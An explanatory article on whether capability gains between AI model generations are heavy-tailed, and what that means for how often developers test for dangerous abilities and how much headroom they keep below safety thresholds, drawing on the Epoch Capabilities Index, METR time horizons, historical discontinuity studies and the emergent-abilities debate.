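# Are capability jumps between AI model generations heavy-tailed, and how often should models be tested?

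## Why the size of the next capability jump matters for safety testing

A capability jump is the gain in measured ability from one record-setting AI model to the next. The size of these jumps matters for safety because developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and then rely on the results while they train and release further models.

When a developer tests a new model and finds it below the level it considers dangerous, it must decide how long that result holds before another test is due, and how far below that level a model must be to go ahead without stronger protections. Both decisions require some view of how much more capable the next model could be.

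Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, reports tests for chemical and biological risk. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the next level, at which a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. The company released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Fable 5. The report is dated September 1, 2026, twelve weeks after Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, dated June 9. At that pace, the model a finding describes is no longer the newest after about three months.

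Testing every model before its release reduces the difficulty but does not remove it. The nonprofit evaluator METR does not evaluate every notable release, and one of its standard evaluations takes at least one to two weeks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it keeps up to date. Safeguards may take longer to build than a test takes to run, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model may have nothing ready to contain it. For this reason, evaluators have begun to look ahead. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 as progress in judging how likely people are to catastrophically lose control of an AI system. That evaluation considered the risk from models expected soon afterwards as well as from GPT-5 itself.

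### Thresholds and headroom

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's rules require stronger safeguards. Developers set these thresholds in frontier safety policies, which are published rules for when to test for dangerous capabilities and how to respond to the results. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to evaluate its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish its findings. One such threshold is CB-2, the level that Mythos 5.1 fell short of. A model's headroom is the distance between its measured capability and a threshold, and a developer's safety margin is the headroom it requires before proceeding without stronger safeguards.

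CB-2 is defined in words, so Anthropic's staff have to judge the headroom below it from many separate tests, some with human participants and some automated. A general measure of capability can't replace those tests, since a model could improve greatly in biology but only slightly elsewhere. It can, however, show how steadily models as a whole have advanced, over more generations than any one test of a dangerous ability has covered.

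### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most measures of AI capability start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let researchers compare models. The frontier is the best measured capability of any model up to a given date, and a model that raises it sets a record.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain why a single benchmark makes a poor long-run record. It can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one if both score 0 percent, or a good model from a superb one if both score 100 percent. It separates models only between those extremes, and models pass through that range quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimates that a benchmark takes one to three years to saturate, meaning that the leading models score near its top, so each benchmark covers few model generations.

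The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one scale to get round this. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI estimates all of these together from the scores of many models on many benchmarks, using the formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

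expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. In Epoch AI's worked example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A rise in capability from 140 to 150 on the index lifts the expected score from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. The same capability gain therefore looks much larger on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML.

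ECI scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. In theory, a ten-point gain is an equally impressive advance anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, so an old model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic's own version, the AECI, uses the same method but adds internal benchmarks. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with the public ones.

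### The time horizon

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure.

METR computes a model's time horizon in three steps. First, skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes an average (the geometric mean) of the successful times as each task's length. Second, the AI model attempts each task several times. Third, METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

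Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve in a form equivalent to this one:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and a and b are two numbers that METR fits for each model. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 raised to the power a/b. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, which gives an a/b of 2. GPT-5's is about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which gives roughly 7.1. The difference, a little over 5, is the number of times the horizon doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

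A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The human times are also less reliable than they look, because METR had no usable timings for 29 percent of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

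Nguyen and Fithian describe a trade-off between the two measures. The time horizon has an easily understood unit, but it depends on one set of tasks with known human times. The ECI can combine many benchmarks because it does without such a unit. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Both measures become unreliable for the most capable models unless someone adds harder tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since moved to new, harder tasks, on which public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours.

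### Even steps and rare leaps

Suppose a threshold were a fixed score, ten ECI points above the best current model, and successive models gained three points on average.

In one scenario, the steps cluster around that average, and each is between two and four points. Neither of the next two models can cross the threshold, because two steps add at most eight points. If the developer wants more time, it can double its margin to 20 points, which guarantees that the next four models stay below the threshold.

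In the other world, nine in ten steps add one point and one in ten adds 21, so the average is still three. Most of the time this world looks safer than the first, because the frontier barely moves. But each new model has a one-in-ten chance of landing 11 points past the threshold, with a gain larger than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Doubling the margin to 20 points gives almost no extra protection at the next release, because a 21-point step would still pass the threshold.

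A developer would also struggle to tell from its early releases whether capability jumps are heavy-tailed, because the first few jumps are usually small either way. If each release independently has a one-in-ten chance of being a large jump, there is a 59 percent chance that the first five are all small, and still a 35 percent chance that the first ten are.

Real capability jumps would come in more than two sizes. A distribution has a heavy tail when the probability of larger values falls so slowly that very large ones remain a practical concern.

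### What a doubling time leaves out

Public discussion of AI progress mostly concerns averages, particularly the doubling time of the time horizon, which Kinniment and colleagues put at about 3.6 months in November 2026. At that rate, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.7 in the twelve weeks between Anthropic's two system cards. Anyone planning for the next few years needs such a figure, but it is not enough to estimate the chance that the next model will bring a fivefold increase, because equal steps can produce the same doubling time as many tiny steps and one huge one.

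*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, advises them to watch the slope of the curve more than its latest point. It argues that if the trend continues, it makes little difference whether the best model's time horizon is 12 hours or 16. This is sensible for a government preparing for 2029, but a tester with a 14-hour threshold needs to know which figure is right, because the model has crossed the threshold only if it is 16.

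The slope is also easier to measure than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times moved by less than 10 percent under every variation of the method. The horizons of individual models were much less stable. A systematic error in the human task times, as large as the ordinary spread between people, would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the slope, but it directly changes the estimated headroom between a model and a fixed threshold.

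Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how quickly a trend-based forecast can start to look too low. In mid-January 2026, the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run doubling time implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised her median guess to 24 because recent progress looked faster. By February 20, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The older trend, with a doubling time of seven months, would have predicted between six and seven hours.

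It is unclear whether Opus 4.6 was a large jump. The 95 percent confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could have been exactly on the old trend or had thirteen times its predecessor's horizon. A tester with a ten-hour threshold could not have said with any confidence whether the model exceeded it.

Telling which of the two imagined worlds AI development resembles requires knowing how large past jumps have been, with single leaps separated from lasting changes of pace. It also requires knowing whether the largest jumps reflect the models or the scale used to measure them, and whether a few dozen record-setting models are enough to show how often very large jumps occur. How often developers should test, and how much headroom they should keep, depends on those answers and on whether they get any warning of a very large jump. Whether their policies and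 the law require that much testing and headroom is a further question.

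## Jumps, discontinuities and accelerations

When a new model scores far above the previous best, people variously say that AI has jumped, that it has broken its trend, or that progress has sped up. These claims differ, and a developer setting a safety margin would respond differently to each.

A capability jump is the new record score minus the old one. The residual is the new score minus the score that the earlier trend predicted for that date. A discontinuity is a very large residual, and researchers often state its size as the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to cover it. An acceleration is a lasting increase in the slope of the trend, so detecting one requires scores from more than one model.

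### An outlier or a new trend

Suppose a new model appears every three months and the first six score 100, 102, 104, 106, 108 and 114. The latest jump is six points. Each earlier jump was two points, so the trend predicted 110. The residual is four points, or half a year of progress at the old rate.

The sixth score has at least three possible explanations. The test may have happened to suit that model, in which case later scores will return to the old trend line. The developer may have found a real improvement that it can't repeat, in which case scores will rise at the old rate from a higher level. Or the pace may have tripled, to six points per model.

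| Explanation of the sixth score | Seventh model | Eighth model | Ninth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fluke | 112 | 114 | 116 |
| A single real gain, then the old pace | 116 | 118 | 120 |
| A new pace of six points per model | 120 | 126 | 132 |

The seventh model would answer the question if tests were perfectly accurate, but capability scores have sizeable errors. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which corresponds to a standard error of about two points. Errors of that size in the sixth and seventh scores could easily make it hard to tell 116 from 120.

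A standard formula gives the number of models a developer would need. If each score has an error with standard deviation s, the slope of a line through m evenly spaced scores has a standard error of

s · √(12 / (m(m² − 1)))

If s is two points, the slope estimated from the sixth model and two later ones has a standard error of about 1.4 points per model. That is enough to distinguish a pace of six points per model from the old pace of two, if the developer accepts a difference of two standard errors as adequate evidence. The developer would need three later models to detect an increase to four points per model, and five, or fifteen months of releases, to detect an increase to three. Real cases would take longer, because the calculation assumes that the developer knows the old pace exactly and that true gains don't vary from model to model.

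Suppose a capability threshold is set at 125. At the faster pace, the eighth model crosses it with a score of 126. The developer can't tell the two paces apart before the eighth model, so by the time the acceleration is clear, a model that needs stronger safeguards already exists.

The same disagreement arises with real data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. *METR Time Horizons*, whose subtitle puts current growth at tenfold a year, gives a different reading in a footnote about a stricter version of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. On that measure, the data look like stagnation after GPT-4, then rapid improvement as developers scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), then a return to the earlier slope after OpenAI's o3.

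### How release gaps change the jump

The size of a jump also depends on how long the world waited for it:

jump = rate of progress × time since the last record + deviation from the trend

If capability rises at a steady 15 ECI points a year, roughly the recent pace, each new record will be a jump of just under four points when records come every three months, and 15 points when they come once a year.

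How large a jump GPT-5 made in August 2025 depends on which model it is compared with. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 61 OpenAI releases GPT-5* judged that the model was not a step-change over competing systems or even OpenAI's own recent ones. On the ECI, GPT-5 scored 24.2 points above GPT-4 but only 1.25 above o3-pro, which had set the previous record two months earlier. Epoch AI's data contain nine records between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 24.2-point gain came in ten steps, none larger than six points.

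Time horizons show the same effect. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. But GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, as Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* points out, while GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4. The horizon therefore doubled every 6.6 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and every 6.2 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so progress was slightly faster during the smaller jump. Which jump was larger also depends on the estimate of GPT-4's horizon. The ratios assume just over five minutes, and an estimate of four minutes would change them to about 27 and 34.

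Irregular gaps between records make jumps vary in size even when progress is perfectly steady. If records arrive at random moments, at a constant average rate, about one gap in twenty is more than three times the average length. With steady progress, about one jump in twenty would then be more than three times the average size. The distribution of these jumps has an exponential tail, which is not heavy, but in a short list of records a few large jumps could look like evidence of a heavy tail.

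Dividing each jump by the time it took gives unstable results when the gap is short. In Epoch AI's data, o3 scored 2.7 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro and came out seven days later, a pace of 142 points a year. Another Epoch AI table has an earlier release date for the Gemini model and slightly different scores, which lowers the pace to 55. Subtracting the expected progress from each jump is more stable. At 15 points a year, a week accounts for 0.3 points, which leaves a residual of 2.4 points in the first table.

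Testers still need the raw jump as well as the residual, because crossing a threshold depends on a model's total gain, whether that gain came from a long wait between models or a sudden advance.

### What a list of records leaves out

Epoch AI's analysis covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which only 17 raised the frontier. Each record must exceed the one before it, so every step between records is positive, even though many new models score below the current best.

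Even without any progress, chance alone can produce a series of upward steps in the record score. If scores were drawn from an unchanging distribution, the nth model would have a 1/n chance of setting a record, whatever the distribution's shape. Over 149 models, these chances add up to between five and six expected records, clearly fewer than the 17 that occurred.

*Records in a changing world* explains how a steady trend changes this pattern. Without a trend, records become ever rarer, while with a linear one their rate settles at a constant level. *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (2010) writes the model as

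Xₙ = Yₙ + cn

where Yₙ is random variation and c is the progress per observation. In the long run, the frontier must rise by c per model on average. If only one model in five sets a record, the average jump between records must therefore be five times c. A crowd of weaker models makes the typical jump look large compared with the progress per release.

A list of record scores also leaves out evidence of flukes. In the invented series, if the score of 114 was a fluke, the seventh model scores 112. That drop is the best sign that something was wrong with the earlier result, but it never enters the list, which goes from 108 to 114 and then to 116 nine months later. A reader would see a six-point jump followed by a slow period.

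### The AI Impacts investigation

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for discontinuities in the history of technology to help judge how likely abrupt progress in AI is. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, measures the size of each one in years:

size = (new record − last record) / previous yearly rate − years since the last record

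Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time corrects for release gaps, since a long-delayed step of the expected size counts as a discontinuity of zero. AI Impacts recorded every discontinuity of at least ten years and classed those of at least a hundred as large.

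According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers usually found the previous rate by assuming linear or exponential growth and taking the average rate between two data points. To separate outliers from new trends, they generally kept the old rate after one discontinuity and switched to a faster one after two in a row.

They then judged whether each discontinuity was "robust", meaning that it clearly departed from an established trend. When the data are noisy or sparse, the trend is so uncertain that even a large departure from the best guess may be unsurprising.

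*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 37 trends, which AI Impacts now counts as 38. Ten events caused robust discontinuities of more than a century, and five caused robust ones of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 events caused departures of at least ten years, many of them more than a century, but from trends too unclear for the departures to be remarkable.

The George Washington Bridge is among the ten. According to *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020), the record for the longest suspension span rose from 176 to 564 metres between 1826 and 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the bridge added more than 500 metres to the record, which put it about 130 years ahead of the trend. Nuclear weapons were a far larger discontinuity, of roughly 7,000 years. The power of explosives relative to the same weight of TNT had risen from around 0.5 to 2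 over about a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 in 1945. The Fairey Delta 2, a jet that broke the airspeed record in 1956, was only 19 years ahead of the trend.

Some famous advances departed only slightly from earlier trends. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the previous trend in labelling errors. Chess programs' ratings rose so smoothly that Grace called a point four years ahead of the trend "eye-catching".

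These sizes depend on the trend the researcher chooses. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Against a linear or exponential trend, it was about 400 years early. But warships had been growing in size along an even steeper curve, and against that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early.

Hindsight can also change which trend a jump is measured against. Korzekwa notes that later voyages showed that the speed of Atlantic steamships had been rising linearly, which puts the first transatlantic flight about 500 years ahead of the trend. A forecaster at the time would have seen an exponential trend and been much less surprised. AI Impacts mostly chose to describe what happened, but a developer choosing a safety margin has to judge the trend without hindsight, as the forecaster did.

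The investigation also suggests that discontinuities and accelerations tend to occur together. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, in 1987 a new compound raised the record temperature for superconductivity, the conduction of electricity without resistance, by 140 years' worth of progress, and the pace of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a developer that sees a large jump should prepare for further fast progress.

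### Why the counts are not a base rate

Robust discontinuities of more than a century appeared in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 percent. AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions from acquaintances, the public and searches for abrupt-looking graphs, and favoured cases that seemed likely to contain a discontinuity, so the 32 percent can't be applied to an arbitrary technology. The group describes its result as at most "a loose upper bound" on how common discontinuities are in similar trends.

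Four of the ten largest robust events come from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic, so the ten are not independent cases. However, AI Impacts examined some trends over short periods and may have missed discontinuities outside them, which would make its count too low.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, had run into the same difficulty in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. He examined the Great Eastern but warned that it was weak evidence about base rates, because he had noticed it precisely for being surprising. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere (2020) therefore took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had not been looking for abrupt progress. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24 percent of the 50 technologies.

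Sempere guessed that a third of the big discontinuities would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust ones, which gave him a roughly 10 percent chance that a technology would have one in its lifetime. For technologies that do have a discontinuity, the average wait was 88 years, counted from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later, so he estimated the chance at about 1 percent a year. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 0.1 percent a year for a technology chosen at random.

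Sempere's sample is fairer than AI Impacts' but his measurements are weaker, since he relied mostly on encyclopedia articles and his own judgement. A commenter from AI Impacts provided a partial check: the group had investigated eight of the 50 technologies, and Sempere had classed seven of those as plausibly big discontinuities, while AI Impacts had found three. That is close to the one-third Sempere assumed, though eight cases can't establish much. For AI, he raised his estimate to a 30 percent chance of a large and robust discontinuity, at about 2 percent a year if one occurs, and said he had not made the adjustment in a principled way.

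### What the sizes suggest about tails

The robust discontinuities range from 19 years, for the Fairey Delta 2, to about 8,500, for Egypt's Pyramid of Djoser. That range looks like a very heavy tail, but there are too few moderate discontinuities for a power law in which an event ten times larger is ten times rarer. Under that law, the ten discontinuities of more than a century should come with about ninety of between ten and a hundred years, and AI Impacts found five. Including the less certain cases, and counting each affected trend separately, there were 49 moderate discontinuities and 39 large ones.

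The selection of cases explains such numbers more simply than an extraordinarily heavy tail would. People remember and suggest dramatic events, and small departures are harder to distinguish from noise.

Measuring discontinuities in years of progress at the previous rate also widens the range of sizes. AI Impacts measured the Eiffel Tower as a discontinuity of about 10,000 years in the record for the tallest structure ever built, but of only 54 years in the record for the tallest freestanding structure then in existence. For more than four thousand years, nobody had built anything much taller than the largest pyramid, so the all-time record had been rising extremely slowly. Dividing an ordinary increase in metres by that near-zero rate gives an enormous number of years.

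The investigation establishes that rare steps can make up a noticeable part of progress. In a sample chosen to contain them, large robust discontinuities accounted for 1.4 percent of new data points on average but 14 percent of total progress. Grace left open how steps of all sizes are distributed, which an estimate of the tail would require.

A ten-year cut-off is also very high for fast-moving technologies. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret AI project costing about a trillion dollars when the largest known ones cost around $100 million. At the rate AI training was then growing, the project would have been slightly under four years ahead of the trend. On the ECI, ten years of progress at the recent pace is about 150 points, three times the rise in Epoch AI's data from late 2021 to late 2025. A residual of ten points would by itself close the gap to a threshold ten points away,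 but it equals about eight months of progress, far below AI Impacts' smallest category.

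## How the measuring scale changes the tail

Whether capability jumps are heavy-tailed depends on the scale. The jumps in the same series of models can be light-tailed when measured in doublings of the time horizon and heavy-tailed when measured in hours.

### From doublings to hours

Suppose each record-setting model adds X doublings to the time horizon, and X follows an exponential distribution with mean m. The chance of a step larger than x is then

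P(X > x) = e^(−x/m)

This tail is not heavy. But a step of x doublings multiplies the horizon by 2^x, so the ratio R of the new horizon to the old one exceeds r exactly when X exceeds log₂ r. Substituting that into the first formula gives

P(R > r) = e^(−log₂(r)/m) = r^(−1/(m ln 2))

The ratio follows a power law, which is a heavy-tailed distribution. Its tail index, the exponent that determines how fast the chance of large values falls, is 1/(m ln 2), where m is the average step in doublings. A lower index means a heavier tail. If m is 0.7, the index is about 2.1. The gain in hours has the same index, because subtracting the old horizon makes no difference far out in the tail.

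With that average, the next record has a 24 percent chance of at least doubling the horizon and a 0.9 percent chance (one in 115) of multiplying it by at least ten. If the current record is ten hours, the average gain is about 9.4 hours. A forecaster who knew only this 9.4-hour average, and assumed that gains in hours were exponentially distributed, would put the chance of a tenfold jump at about one in 14,000.

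Averages also become unreliable. A power law has a finite variance only if its index is above 2, and a finite mean only if it is above 1. The variance is finite when the average step is 0.7 doublings but infinite when it is 0.75. At 1.44 doublings the mean becomes infinite too, and the average of past jumps in hours would never converge, however many models a researcher collected.

If steps measured in doublings follow a bell curve, the ratios follow a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed but less so than any power law. If no step can exceed three doublings, the largest possible ratio is eight.

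The chance that the next record crosses a given threshold is the same whether headroom is measured in doublings or in hours. For a ten-hour model and a 40-hour threshold, the headroom is two doublings, or 30 hours, and the chance is 5.7 percent. But doubling the headroom moves the threshold further on the doubling scale. Four doublings put it at 160 hours and cut the chance to 0.3 percent, whereas 60 hours of headroom puts it at 70 hours and cuts the chance only to 1.8 percent.

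### Scores with a ceiling

Jumps in a benchmark score that runs from 0 to 100 percent can't be heavy-tailed, because none can exceed 100 points, but they can still be large. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get every one right. If the model succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If its success rate per step rises to 97 percent, it completes the task about 54 percent of the time.

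Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the length of task, H, that a model completes with probability s when each step succeeds with probability p:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The same improvement therefore looks very different on different measures:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success per step | 90% | 97% |
| Success on a 20-step task | 12% | 54% |
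| Success on a 200-step task | almost 0% | 0.2% |
| Length of task completed half the time | 6.6 steps | 22.8 steps |

A tester who used only the 200-step task would see almost no progress.

Task length has no upper limit, so it can have a heavy tail even when the underlying accuracy can't. Suppose the next model's error rate per step is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the current rate. When errors are rare, task length is inversely proportional to the error rate, so the chance that it grows more than r-fold is 1/r. This is a power law with an index of 1, which has an infinite mean.

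Real models don't make errors at a constant rate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but without written reasoning, even the best fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. Seeing their own earlier mistakes made models more likely to err again, unless they reasoned before answering.

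*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar departure from the simple formula. On repetitive tasks, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed faster than a constant error rate would predict. This happened in all 19 combinations of model and task. Because the collapse is so steep, a new model that stays accurate up to a slightly greater length can score near 100 percent on a task of fixed length where its predecessor scored near zero.

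### The dispute over emergent abilities

Leaps like this started a long argument about whether AI models gain abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of short arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero until the model reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), then rose sharply.

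The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of word meanings in context, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google's much larger PaLM later beat chance without a major change of design.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced the leaps. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the chance p of getting each token right rises smoothly with model size, the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is roughly p to the power L. As with the 20-step task, plotting this chance against model size gives a flat line followed by a steep rise.

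"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of scoring rule can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, using GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. Performance improved smoothly with model size when the score counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer. Under the strict scoring, even the smallest models scored above chance once there were more test questions. The paper also examined claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92 percent appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave full credit for ranking the right option first and nothing otherwise.

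Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. They thought this explanation incomplete, partly because leaps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring has a sharp cut-off of its own. On several such tasks, the leaps of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under a score that used the probability the model gave each option.

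The mirage argument is less reassuring for safety testing than it sounds. If a dangerous procedure fails unless every step is right, the all-or-nothing score is the closest measure of the harm, and a jump in that score reflects a real jump in the model's ability to complete the procedure. The smoother score is still useful because it can show progress while the all-or-nothing score remains near zero.

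Later work found a turning point in performance that a change of scoring did not remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On two sets of exam questions and a set of maths problems, models performed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. On the exam questions, the turning point was the same when models were scored by the probability they gave to the correct answer. Scores climbed gradually after that point, so the results are better evidence for a change of slope than for a single large jump.

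Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offered an explanation that fits neither camp, which is that sudden leaps can come from random variation between training runs. They trained small models hundreds of times on the same addition task, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of models that could add numbers longer than those in their training data and one of models that couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would see a sudden leap wherever one run failed and the next succeeded. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score.

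The same researchers found two clusters again when they partly reset a small language model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture containing exam questions. This second result is weaker evidence about dangerous abilities, because the clusters differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirmed that emergence varies with the random seed and found that its timing within a training run is also random. Transplanting a few attention heads, the components that direct a model to relevant earlier text, made an ability appear earlier than it did naturally.

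By then the dispute had moved from whether leaps are real to when a smooth trend can be trusted. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed published data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that task performance closely followed a simple scaling trend in only 39 percent of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that an abrupt benchmark curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They would look inside the model for a new mechanism that explains the ability, which researchers have not yet done for most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list.

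A developer usually trains only one model of its largest size. If Zhao and colleagues' result holds at that scale, chance determines which of the two clusters that model falls in, so the run could be unusually successful even when the average trend is smooth.

### What an ECI point means

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns percentage scores into a scale without a ceiling. Solving its formula for a model's capability C, given its score s on a benchmark of difficulty D and slope α, gives

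C = D + (1/α) · ln(s / (1 − s))

The last term is the logarithm of the odds of success. On this scale, a rise from 50 to 73 percent equals a rise from 73 to 88 percent, or from 88 to 95 percent. A few percentage points near the ceiling can therefore correspond to many ECI points. With the slopes implied by Epoch AI's worked example, a rise from 95 to 99 percent would correspond to about eight ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 20 on WeirdML. On a 100-question benchmark with WeirdML's slope, going from 95 to 99 correct answers would therefore produce a gain as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

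The index reduces this problem by combining many benchmarks and penalising extreme estimates. Each model still has few scores. Ho and colleagues first fitted the method to 1,324 scores from 179 models, or about seven per model. They warned that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well.

The ECI's zero and the size of its points are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all predicted benchmark scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. GPT-5's ECI score of 150 therefore doesn't make it 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130. Two gains can be compared, but only if the assumed curve relating capability to benchmark scores is right. Under the ECI's curve, raising a benchmark score from 99 to 99.9 percent takes almost the same capability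 gain as raising it from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. If Epoch AI had based the curve on the normal distribution, an older choice in educational testing, the second gain would be 18 percent smaller than the first. The choice of curve partly determines how large the most extreme jumps appear.

A single number also hides differences between abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images.

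In their data, the correspondence between ECI points and doublings of the time horizon accounted for 85 percent of the variation in log time horizons. Jumps measured in ECI points should therefore have roughly the same kind of tail as jumps measured in doublings, and a lighter tail than jumps measured in hours.

### Unequal doublings

METR's original method assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve, f, which could rise at different rates but never fall:

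log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · f(log₂ t)

The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian checked the result by predicting outcomes on groups of tasks they had left out of the fitting. Their two versions of the flexible model outperformed the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models, so the finding changes the size of some older jumps much more than that of recent ones.

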